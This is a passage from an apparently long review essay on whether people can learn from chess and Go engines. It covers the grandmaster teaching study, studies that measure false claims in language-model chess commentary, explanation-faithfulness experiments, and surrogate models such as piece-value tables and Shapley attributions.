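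Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious moves, so a hint to do so should affect them less than it would weaker players. This is reasonable, but even a world champion will use ten minutes differently after such a hint. Training the student networks on a concept also improved their play in unrelated positions, which is another reason for caution.

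A good control group would have been grandmasters who spent the same hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to positions that had no concept in common. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would have added nothing. The researchers ran this comparison with their student networks but not with people. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* requires that people improve more than a comparison group before we can say a machine taught them anything, and by that standard the grandmaster study can't yet show that AlphaZero taught the grandmasters.

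All the puzzles in the final test were prototypes of the concepts, so a general preference for odd moves did little to lower the players' scores. The researchers could have added puzzles where the odd move fails, for example by changing the bishop position so that the detour only wastes time.

Using different puzzles before and after is a fairly minor problem. Schut and colleagues assigned them to the two tests at random, so the later ones were not systematically easier. With only four puzzles per concept, one batch can still be easier by chance, but these differences should partly cancel out over 13 concepts. The lack of a later retest is more serious, because recalling a pattern soon after an hour's study is much easier than using it in a tournament the next month.

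The study may also have understated what grandmasters can learn because it taught them by examples alone. Schut and colleagues chose this method because it resembles ordinary chess training, in which students solve puzzles on a theme, and because a written explanation could be wrong or could force a new idea into existing terms. But a grandmaster who preferred e3 to g5 couldn't play e3 against AlphaZero and see what went wrong. They suggest allowing this in future work, and think more time might also have led to deeper insight.

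Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use language models to try to put such ideas into words. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that an AI teacher should adapt its lessons to what the learner already knows. The grandmaster study had only four players, each studying different concepts, so it can't show whether a player failed to learn a concept because it was hard or because it didn't suit them.

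### From the preprint to the journal

In the preprint's abstract, Schut and colleagues write "we show that this is possible", meaning that people can draw on the hidden knowledge of AI systems. They are more careful in places in the journal article, where they give counts as well as percentages and say that the results should only be seen as a proof of concept. An abstract on the website of their Oxford research group also mentions a "preliminary human study" and its small scale.

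The caution is inconsistent, though. The abstract in *PNAS* concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. It says there were four grandmasters but doesn't warn that this is a small sample. The article calls the average gain per concept statistically significant, but later says, more accurately, that a larger study is important for drawing statistical conclusions.

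No other team appears to have repeated the teaching experiment. The closest follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), applies the contrast between preferred and weaker lines to Leela Chess Zero but involves no human learners. Poupart trained a second network to break Leela's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method separates the features that the two lines share from those that differ between them.

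Some of the features looked meaningful, including one that seemed to represent protecting pieces and another that seemed to represent threats by a rook. But Poupart picked these examples by hand, and every club player knows both ideas. More importantly, the features barely distinguished good plans from worse ones. When a simple classifier used them to predict which kind of line a position came from, it reached an F1 score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common. This doesn't contradict Schut and colleagues, who fitted a separate vector to each concept and then discarded nearly all of them, but it gives little independent support to the idea that contrasting good lines with worse ones reliably uncovers new concepts.

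Outsiders can check only part of the original work. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used, so anyone can test AlphaZero's answers with Stockfish or give the puzzles to other players. They withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy, and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot re-mark the grandmasters' answers or extract new concepts from the same network, although Poupart released code for trying something similar with Leela.

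A larger experiment with the published puzzles seems feasible. If half of the gain came from practice and from knowing what kind of answer to expect, a control group would score about 36% and the taught group 46%. A rough calculation suggests that researchers would need about 30 players in each group, with 12 test puzzles per player, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. There are too few world champions to fill both groups, so most participants would have to be other grandmasters and international masters. Schut and colleagues warn that a different group of players may need a different way of teaching.

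## Do explanations in words help people use an engine's choices?

Written explanations help amateurs find an engine's moves while they can see the text. In one experiment, novices who had read explanations also won more endgames when they could no longer see them. There is no comparable evidence for experts. Researchers have asked strong players which explanations they prefer, but haven't tested whether reading them leads to better moves.

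The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study saw AlphaZero's moves without any text, and players who consult an engine at home get little more than that. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks players can still disagree with an engine but have "lost the ability to explain why".

Explaining an engine's choice means turning a number and a line of moves into a reason that also applies to other positions. Suppose Stockfish rates a knight move 0.9 pawns above the next-best move, and its main line runs for ten more moves. By the end, White's knight stands in the centre, each side has lost a bishop, and Black's rook has no good squares. Any of these could be the reason for the knight move, and the line doesn't show which.

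### True, faithful and useful

An explanation can be true of the position, faithful to the engine's reasons, or useful to the reader, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose an engine pushes a pawn to h6 because the lines it searched end with Black's king trapped, but the search missed a defence that saves Black. An explanation that the move traps the king would be faithful to the engine's reasons but false of the position.

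| Explanation of the move | True | Faithful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pawn is now two steps from promotion. | Yes | No | No |
| Black's king can't escape. | No | Yes | No |
| A pawn on h6 always gives White the advantage. | No | No | Yes, for some players |

The remark about promotion is correct but unrelated to the engine's plan. The claim about the king exactly matches the engine's assessment, but that assessment is wrong. The rule about h6 is false and the engine doesn't use it, but a player who has never considered the push may get better results by following it.

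In one puzzle that Cui and colleagues gave to students, a language model correctly recommended that White start by capturing on d5 with the queen, but misidentified the captured knight as a pawn. A student who followed the advice would have played the right move for a partly false reason.

### How often is chess commentary false?

Truth is the easiest property to check, because software can look up where the pieces are and which moves are legal. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain 325 chess moves to a club player. They split each commentary into small claims, which a language model checked with the help of chess software. One commentary praised a queen move to e4 for centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to enter along the e-file. The queen was in the centre, but it didn't attack b4, and a pawn blocked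 the file.

For 125 of the moves, the researchers also had a list of the ideas that human annotators considered important. The table shows how the models did with and without access to Stockfish and other chess tools while writing.

| Model | False claims, no tools | False claims, tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
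| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Tools made every model more accurate, but they didn't reliably help the models pick out what mattered. With tools, GPT-5.4 more than halved its false claims but covered no more of the experts' ideas. Gemini's coverage fell because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing about 25 of the 125 moves. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but choosing the important facts is a separate skill.

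The true error rates may be higher than these. The automatic checker missed the error in 21% of the claims that four human players all confidently marked as wrong. It also rejected some valid claims, so it is unclear how far off the rates are.

Fluent writing isn't a reliable sign of accuracy for readers or language models. Hebbar and colleagues tried an earlier automatic judge that grades commentary without checking each claim against the board. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of the commentaries GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half the claims were false. Hebbar and colleagues note that they didn't test whether any of the commentary was useful to readers.

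### Finding reasons that carry over

A true statement about a chess position may not explain why one move is better than another. "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true after the better of two moves and false after the worse one, yet have no bearing on who has the better position. Press and Golubev designed a method called BinProp to find reasons that hold in more than one position.

BinProp first builds a library of motifs. A motif is a short program that answers yes or no about a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. A language model writes one, and the method tests it on 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. In half of them Stockfish puts the player to move ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and in the other half behind by the same amount. The motif's general value is

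$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{losing})$$

Being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp discards any motif whose $\Delta$ is one point or less. To avoid near-duplicates, if more than 70% of the winning positions that satisfy a motif also satisfy an existing one, BinProp keeps only the one with the larger $\Delta$. The language model receives the results and tries again, for 100 rounds in total.

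To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp has Stockfish play out several continuations after each, then looks for motifs that are true after the better move and false after the weaker one. A motif's fit is the lower of its two success rates. If it is true in all four sample positions after the better move and false in three of the four after the weaker one, its fit is 75%. BinProp ranks the motifs by $\Delta$ times fit and keeps the top three. A language model then puts them into plain sentences, while a program checks facts such as where the pieces stand.

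The researchers score a motif on 24 new positions. Eight come from continuations of the better move and eight from continuations of the weaker one. The other eight are what they call nearby negatives, which start with the better move but include a later mistake that throws the advantage away. A nearby negative can look almost identical to a position in which the player is still better, so it exposes motifs that depend on an irrelevant detail. Black's pawn would still be on d6, for example, although the advantage has gone. The generalisation score is the lowest of the three success rates:

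$$\text{score} = \min(A_{\text{better}},\ A_{\text{weaker}},\ A_{\text{nearby}})$$

A motif scores 25% if it is correct in seven of eight cases after the better move, six of eight after the weaker move, and two of eight nearby negatives.

Press and Golubev tested eight language models on 100 positions from master games. When they simply asked the models for motifs, the scores were very low, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at 3.1%. For one position, the motif it proposed was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true in every nearby negative. With BinProp, Fable 5 reached 29.6%, the highest score of any model, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 6.2% to 20.5%. The eight models gained about 16 percentage points on average (interval 13.5 to 17.9).

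The gain is clear, but 29.6% is still low. Random guessing would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three success rates would average about 35%. Real motifs can do worse because positions from the same game resemble one another. A motif often gives the same result for all of them, and one that always returns yes scores zero. The average therefore mixes motifs that work well with many that don't work at all.

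There is better evidence that the score measures something worthwhile. When Press and Golubev used sets of ten motifs as a simple evaluator to pick the better of two continuations, sets with higher scores matched Stockfish's choice more often.

The score applies to the programs, though, not the sentences people read, and some of the programs are far too complicated to learn. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs, and named one of them "Consolidated queenless material lead or dual margin-trump parity edge". A reader sees only the facts that made the motif true in the current position, such as a bishop attacking two squares near the king. She can't recover the general rule from those facts, so she may not know when to apply it again.

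Most of the simpler motifs are familiar ones, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. A language model proposes the motifs from what people have written about chess, so BinProp is unlikely to reveal ideas that nobody has had. This is less of a drawback if, as Schut and colleagues' conjecture suggests, players mostly lack a sense of which familiar idea matters in which position.

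### Is it the real reason?

Press and Golubev don't claim that their motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning. BinProp uses the positions that Stockfish's lines lead to, without analysing the inside of Stockfish's neural network. A motif could therefore distinguish good positions from bad ones perfectly even if the network relied on something else.

Language models that choose their own moves raise the same question, because they may pick a move and then invent a reason for it. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) tested this with 200 endgame puzzles. GPT-4.1-mini chose a move and explained it, and Parfenova removed every explicit mention of the move from the explanation. If the explanation contained the actual reason, another reader should be able to work out the move from the position and the remaining text.

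On 50 of the puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B identified GPT-4.1-mini's move 68% of the time from the full explanation, but only 7.3% of the time after the move's name was removed. From the position alone, it identified the move 4.7% of the time, so the explanation added almost nothing except the name of the move. However, Llama was poor at reading chess and gave a recognisable move in fewer than half of the edited cases, so a strong human player might have recovered more.

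GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves about 39% of the time, but it may just have chosen the same move again when given the same position. It recovered the correct solution to the puzzle only 6–9% of the time, so an explanation can point to a move that isn't good.

Parfenova also found that plausible but irrelevant explanations can do harm. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked all the legal moves in each of the 50 puzzles. It put the correct move in its top three 42% of the time when it saw only the position, but 26% of the time when it also saw a short explanation from a different puzzle. Parfenova did not test whether people are as easily misled.

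These were mostly older models that play chess badly. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes an attempt to solve this problem by building an explainer that plays well. The model, QUEEN, connects Leela Chess Zero's neural network to a small language model, which reads the network's activations while it writes.

QUEEN learns from its own analysis. In each round of training, it writes explanations of the positions after its three most promising moves. A second language model merges these into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trains on the merged explanations that pass a check against Stockfish. Seven rounds raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730.

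QUEEN's explanations improved less than its moves. In ordinary positions, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 66.6% of the time. It scored 2.76 out of 5 for how accurately it used chess ideas such as forks and outposts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although it is more than 600 points weaker at chess. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own style, and no human readers took part. But Bhaskar and colleagues agree that inaccurate explanations are a weakness of their method, because false statements about chess ideas can survive the merging and enter the next round of training.

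They also checked whether QUEEN was merely copying Leela's choice and inventing an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is decent evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that QUEEN's text contains the reasons for its own choice, since a model can just as easily invent a justification for its own move. When the two choose different moves, the text can't be a faithful account of Leela's reasons.

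### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Press and Golubev showed BinProp's explanations to 15 titled players, including nine FIDE Masters and three International Masters. Each question contained two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced using BinProp and one by asking the model directly. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one of the positions was better for White or Black.

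The masters preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two of them judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions where everyone agreed, BinProp won 74.6% of the 71 choices, but the interval is even wider. The masters chose the direct explanations about 40% of the time, even though these usually had very low generalisation scores. Either the score doesn't measure something that masters value, or masters sometimes like reasons that don't hold in other positions.

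Even a strong preference wouldn't show that the masters had learned anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared what people liked with what they learned. They taught online volunteers two chess tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others) and the pin (a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one). When volunteers made a wrong move in practice, they all saw the recommended move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got a specific one, for example that a pawn move forked the king and rook. All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

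The researchers scored speed and accuracy together:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Every puzzle needed two correct moves, so a perfect solution scored 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48 seconds.

| Explanation | Practice | Unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Specific | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, people who read empty explanations scored significantly better than people who read none, but this advantage disappeared in the test. In the test, people who had read specific explanations did significantly better than those who had read empty ones. The three groups were about equally satisfied, and they didn't rate the specific explanations as significantly more informative than the empty ones, so a survey alone would not have shown the difference in learning.

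The group given specific explanations didn't do significantly better than the group given none, so the case for explanations is weaker than that comparison suggests. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes. If one kind of explanation made people more likely to give up, discarding those attempts would distort the comparison. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the experiment shows what good text might achieve, not what a language model can produce.

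In an earlier experiment, the reasons came from an engine. For *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), Das and Chernova recruited 60 non-experts to play chess endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. Every game started from a position that White could win in fewer than five moves.

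One group just practised, and another saw the best move highlighted. A third also read reasons taken from the hand-written terms in Stockfish's old evaluation, such as how many moves a side has available. As well as these reasons, a fourth group read facts a human teacher would mention, such as that the move captures a piece, gives check or leads to checkmate.

Only the group with the added facts won significantly more unaided games than the people who just practised. It also won significantly more than those who saw only the highlighted move, so its members apparently learned something from the text that they wouldn't have learned from the move alone. Reasons from Stockfish's evaluation alone made no significant difference. These results hint that faithful explanations were less useful than human ones, but the difference between the two groups that read explanations wasn't significant, with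 only about 15 people in each.

The reasons from Stockfish's evaluation may not have been very faithful either. When a forced checkmate is a few moves away, Stockfish picks a move because its search finds the mate, and evaluation terms such as the number of available moves hardly matter. The facts that Das and Chernova added may therefore have described the engine's decision better than those terms did. Those facts would be little use to a master, who can see a short checkmate without help.

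### Acting on a written plan

Cui and colleagues tested whether people could use a longer kind of explanation, a written plan. Stockfish first finds its best move in a puzzle, the opponent's three strongest replies, and its own best answer to each, continuing this way to the end. OpenAI's language model o3 then describes this tree of moves in a short paragraph.

Thirty university students each tried 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics, ten without a plan, ten with the book's solution and ten with o3's plan. The researchers rotated the groups of puzzles so that every puzzle appeared in all three conditions. Stockfish evaluated the final position of each attempt, and the researchers converted its evaluation into a winning chance.

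Each attempt received two scores. The easier one is based on the opponent playing the strongest reply. The harder one covers up to three replies and follows the one the student handled worst, which tests whether the student can cope when the opponent leaves the main line.

| | Strongest reply only | Worst of up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Solution from the book | 57.3% | 53.1% |
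| Plan by o3 | 60.4% | 51.3% |
| Perfect play | 72.2% | 72.2% |

On the main line, o3's plan closed 56% of the gap between unaided students and perfect play. When the opponent could choose other replies, it closed only 27%, slightly less than the book's solutions did. The difference between o3's plan and the book's solutions is small enough to be luck, but the gains over having no plan are probably real.

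The students could see the plan the whole time, so these results measure how well they followed it, not how much they absorbed from it. Many plans gave the move to play. Students who had the answer on the screen still fell well short of perfect play, which suggests that a full written plan can be hard to follow.

Language models were poor stand-ins for the students. When o3 played the same puzzles, its own plan helped it more than the book's solutions did on both measures, and it played the main line perfectly. Cui and colleagues warn that models and people may benefit from different kinds of text. The book's solutions were short and focused on the key idea, while o3 tended to list every move.

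A plan that works well in one position may not help in the next. Press and Golubev adapted Cui and colleagues' method to their own test, using Fable 5 to write the plans, and got a generalisation score of only 2.4%. The low score is unsurprising, because the plans describe what to do in a particular position and not what to look for in others.

General ideas have the opposite problem, because a player who knows that a position is about king safety still has to find the move. In a separate set of 100 puzzles, Cui and colleagues gave o3 only a list of the relevant themes, such as fork or king safety. Its average winning chance was 61%, compared with 62% with no help and 81% with a written plan.

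## Can a simpler model reproduce an engine's evaluation faithfully?

Simple models can reproduce the broad outline of an engine's evaluation, such as how much a rook is worth compared with a bishop. They are much worse at reproducing its choice between two decent moves, which is what a player mostly needs. Researchers fit these models, called surrogates, to imitate a complex system, hoping that people can learn the surrogate when they can't learn the original.

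A surrogate can be faithful in two ways. Value fidelity is how closely its evaluations match the engine's, and decision fidelity is how often it ranks the available moves in the same order as the engine. A surrogate can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Five numbers for the pieces

The oldest surrogate in chess is a table of piece values. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the familiar version to the 18th-century Modenese School, which valued a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Later authorities changed these values little. Alan Turing and Bobby Fischer both put the bishop slightly above the knight, and estimates for the queen ranged from 9 to 10.

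Tomašev and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, fitted such a table to games AlphaZero played against itself at about a second per move. They predicted the result of each game from the piece counts alone:

$$g(s) = \tanh(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)$$

Here $d_P$ is how many more pawns the player to move has than the opponent, and the other $d$ terms are the corresponding differences for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The tanh function maps the sum to the range −1 to +1, the scale of AlphaZero's value estimate. The researchers chose the weights $w$ that minimized the average of $(z - g(s))^2$, where $z$ is the actual result, and then divided them all by the pawn's weight. They repeated this for several chess variants.

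| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, standard chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In standard chess the fitted values are close to the traditional ones, so a player learns little from them. They are more useful in the variants, where people have no tradition to rely on and can learn some of the machine's judgement from five numbers. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, and Tomašev and colleagues had already noticed that AlphaZero often gave up a knight for two pawns. A newcomer who relied on the values from standard chess would turn down many good trades.

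The fit does not account for where the pieces stand, how safe the kings are or whether a side still has both bishops. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that AlphaZero's games are less varied than human ones and last longer. Longer games contain more endgames, where rooks do well, which might be why the rook's value is so high.

AlphaZero rarely gives up a pawn for nothing, so when one side is a pawn down in its games, that side often has something in return. A model that only counts pieces will therefore give the pawn too little weight, and dividing by that weight will inflate all the other values. The division also removes the scale, so the table shows that a rook is worth 5.63 pawns but not how much a pawn changes the expected result. That's enough to judge an exchange, but not to reproduce AlphaZero's value estimate.

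McGrath and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the value estimate itself:

$$\hat{v}(s) = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}(s) + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(s)$ is a list of concept scores for the position. The researchers chose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the average absolute error over 100,000 positions, and repeated the fit at many points in AlphaZero's training. With only piece counts as concepts, the weights settled near the traditional piece values after 128,000 of a million training steps.

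They then replaced the piece counts with six scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value estimate after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Space received a low weight, and a score for unusual combinations of pieces contributed almost nothing. Before he knew these results, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik saw a similar order in games between partly trained versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material, and that the one from 64,000 steps was better mainly at judging king safety.

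These weights show which human concepts go together with a high value estimate. They don't show that the network calculates anything like king safety, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge about their methods in general. They also don't show how much of the estimate the six concepts leave unexplained, since king safety could have a large weight even in a surrogate whose predictions were mostly poor.

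### A close number can still pick the wrong move

A made-up example shows how value fidelity and decision fidelity come apart. Suppose move A is really worth $d$ pawns more than move B, and a surrogate's estimates for the two resulting positions are off by $e_A$ and $e_B$. It ranks the moves correctly if

$$d + e_A - e_B > 0$$

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, their difference has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The probability of a correct ranking is therefore

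$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If A is half a pawn better and the standard deviation is one pawn, the surrogate ranks the moves correctly 64% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Real positions usually offer more than two moves. With ten equally good alternatives to A, the same surrogate would pick A only about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing.

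Errors on similar positions are often similar, and then they partly cancel. If their correlation is $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.8 raises the 64% to 79%, although the surrogate's numbers are no more accurate. This is how TD-Gammon could rank backgammon moves well even though its estimates of their value were inaccurate.

A model can also have high value fidelity and still be unable to choose between moves. Suppose an engine evaluates the position at +0.3 pawns after one quiet move and −0.2 after another. Neither move captures anything, so a table of piece values gives the same number for both, say zero. Its average error is only a quarter of a pawn, but it can't tell which move is better. The formula doesn't apply here because the errors aren't random. They differ by 0.5 pawns, exactly the gap between the engine's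 two evaluations.

Some wrong rankings are also worse than others. With independent errors and $s$ equal to one pawn, the surrogate would lose an average of 0.18 pawns when the true gap is half a pawn, about 0.24 when it is one pawn, and only 0.05 when it is three, because it would hardly ever misrank moves that far apart. A surrogate that often disagrees with the engine about nearly equal moves could therefore be a better guide than one that rarely disagrees but sometimes gives away a queen.

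### Adding the rest of the board

The natural way to improve a table of piece values is to account for where the pieces stand. *The Value of Chess Squares* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) estimates a value for each combination of colour, piece and square, such as a white knight on f5. Each side has 304 such combinations, excluding the king. A player wouldn't memorise all 304 values but could remember patterns in them, such as knights being worth more near the centre.

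Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation had nine parts, according to *Giraffe* (2015), which describes an engine that learned its own evaluation. One part gave each piece a value based on the square it stood on. The evaluation also gave a bonus for having both bishops, penalised undefended pieces, and rewarded pieces for the squares they could move to, except those controlled by a less valuable enemy piece. Strong players would recognise all these ideas, but few could add up the scores during a game.

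Tang and colleagues measured how much the surrounding position matters to the value of a piece. They defined the value of piece $x$ in position $P$ as the change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when the piece disappears:

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

They calculated this for about 12 million pieces in positions from grandmaster games, then trained neural networks to predict the values. Networks given only a piece's type, colour and square were off by about 78 centipawns on average. Adding a layer changed the error by less than one centipawn, so a larger surrogate is no more faithful if it still lacks the relevant information.

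A network that also received a compressed description of the whole board was off by about 65 centipawns. In two of the researchers' examples, Black has a bishop on g7. In the first, a solid chain of white pawns blocks the bishop, and this network valued it at 453 centipawns. In the second, the bishop is key to an attack, and the network valued it at 950. The network that didn't receive the board description valued the bishop at 539 in both positions.

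The extra information reduced the error by 16%, but this surrogate is itself a neural network that nobody can interpret. A player could learn from its outputs that a blocked bishop is worth much less than an active one. Most chess books already teach that, and the player would still have to judge how blocked the bishop is.

### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

A surrogate doesn't have to cover every position. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, takes a single position and divides the engine's evaluation among the pieces on the board. He first converts the evaluation from centipawns, $c$, into a winning chance for White:

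$$p(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn becomes a chance of about 59%. Then he calculates each piece's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing out a joint result among the members of a team. For piece $i$ it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of pieces other than kings, $S$ runs over every set of pieces that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is White's winning chance when only the kings and the pieces in $S$ are on the board. In other words, the pieces arrive on an empty board one at a time, and a piece's Shapley value is the average change when it arrives, over all possible orders.

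Suppose White has only a queen and Black only a rook, and the engine gives White a 95% chance. With just the kings, the chance is 50%. If the queen arrives first, it adds 50 points and the rook then takes away 5. If the rook arrives first, it takes away 50 points and the queen then adds 95. The queen's Shapley value is therefore 72.5 points and the rook's is −27.5, and

$$50 + 72.5 - 27.5 = 95$$

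The shares always add up to the engine's evaluation, so value fidelity is perfect in that one position. But taking the black rook off the board would raise White's chances by only 5 points, not by the 27.5 points in its share. Spinnato warns against reading a share as the effect of removing the piece. A Shapley value averages over many imaginary boards, most of which could never arise from the position the player is looking at. Shapley values also don't rank moves, so they have no decision fidelity to measure. To compare two moves, the player would need the engine to evaluate both resulting positions, and those evaluations would already show which move is better.

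The results can still be instructive. In one position, a trapped black rook contributes 0.32 to Black's chances, while an active white rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour, because without it White could often give checkmate. The colours on the diagram give a player a hint about which pieces to examine.

Removing pieces causes several problems, though. The kings have to stay, so the method can't give them any credit, even in a famous position where the best move is a quiet king move. Some of the resulting boards are illegal. Spinnato gives the move to the other side, and if the board is still illegal, he counts it as a draw, which is arbitrary. The number of boards also doubles with each additional piece. With 14 pieces there are 16,384, which took about five minutes on a laptop, but at the start of a game there would be more than a billion.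 He hasn't tested the explanations on learners.

In Go, all stones are alike, so a table of piece values would be useless. Their value depends on how they work together. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), from Quanshi Zhang's research group, measures interactions, or effects that appear only when certain stones are all present. For example, if one stone alone would raise Black's winning chance by 2 points, another by 3, and both together by 10, the extra 5 points are the interaction between them. The researchers collect combinations of stones that recur in several interactions and treat them as shape patterns that players could study.

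An earlier method had good mathematical properties, but it usually produced patterns of many stones, which people would struggle to learn from. The group therefore designed a method that extracts simpler patterns and asked professional players to compare these with conventional Go knowledge. Patterns that agree with that knowledge are reassuring but teach professionals little. Those that conflict with it are more interesting but hard to interpret, because they might be new knowledge, a mistake by the network or a by-product of the method, and a professional who has never seen the pattern can't easily tell which.

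### Rules as a surrogate

People may find yes-or-no rules easier to remember than numbers. Press and Golubev turned the motifs they had discovered with language models, such as whether a player has a dangerous passed pawn, into a simple evaluator:

$$\hat{E}(s) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j f_j(s)$$

Each $f_j$ is 1 if motif $j$ holds in the position and 0 otherwise. The weights were fitted to Stockfish's evaluations of 200,000 positions for many sets of ten motifs. Each resulting evaluator was then tested on whether it scored a continuation of Stockfish's best move higher than a continuation of a weaker move.

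This directly tests decision fidelity. Agreement with Stockfish rose with the motifs' generalisation scores (a correlation of 0.66), but that correlation doesn't show that the best set is a good substitute for Stockfish. The test was also easier than a real game, because the weaker move was always at least three-quarters of a pawn worse and the researchers kept only quiet positions, with no check and no immediate tactic that wins material.

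A surrogate with only ten motifs could still be hard for a player to learn, because each motif could be a program of up to 12,000 characters. The number of terms in a surrogate is therefore a poor measure of how much a person has to learn.

Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, studied rules that suggest moves directly. They took seven patterns that a program from 1992 had learned as logical statements, including the fork, the pin and the discovered check. If a rule matches a position, it suggests up to three moves. Its coverage is the share of positions it matches, and its divergence is

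$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{match}}|} \sum_{p \in P_{\text{match}}} \sum_{i} \frac{\text{error}(m_i, p)}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

where $P_{\text{match}}$ is the set of matching positions and the error is how much worse the engine rates the suggested move $m_i$ than its own choice. Later suggestions count for less. For example, if the first suggestion loses 100 centipawns and the second loses 50, the position adds about 132.

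Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games. All seven diverged more from Stockfish 14 than random legal moves did; random moves scored 328 and the fork rule scored 676. Five of the seven diverged less than random moves from Maia, a program trained to play like a human (here, a beginner). Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play. This makes sense, because they define a fork as any move that attacks the king and another piece at once, and beginners like such moves and often overlook that the opponent can take the forking piece.

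But the comparison with random moves probably makes the rules look worse than they are. Divergence adds up the errors of all the suggested moves, and the random baseline seems to have suggested only one per position. Three suggestions as bad as random moves would score about 700, and all but one of the rules scored lower. The rules also apply mostly in positions where pieces are in contact and a bad move loses more. So the study shows that these rules are far from Stockfish's judgement, but not that a player would do better by moving at random.

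### When a more faithful copy plays worse

The clearest evidence that agreement isn't enough comes from video games. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, RoadRunner and LunarLander, where the player must land a spacecraft softly. They then fitted three kinds of surrogate to each network's choices. The first, a decision tree, reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. The second, logistic regression, gives each action a weighted score and picks the highest. The third, linear regression, calculates a single number and rounds it to the number of an action.

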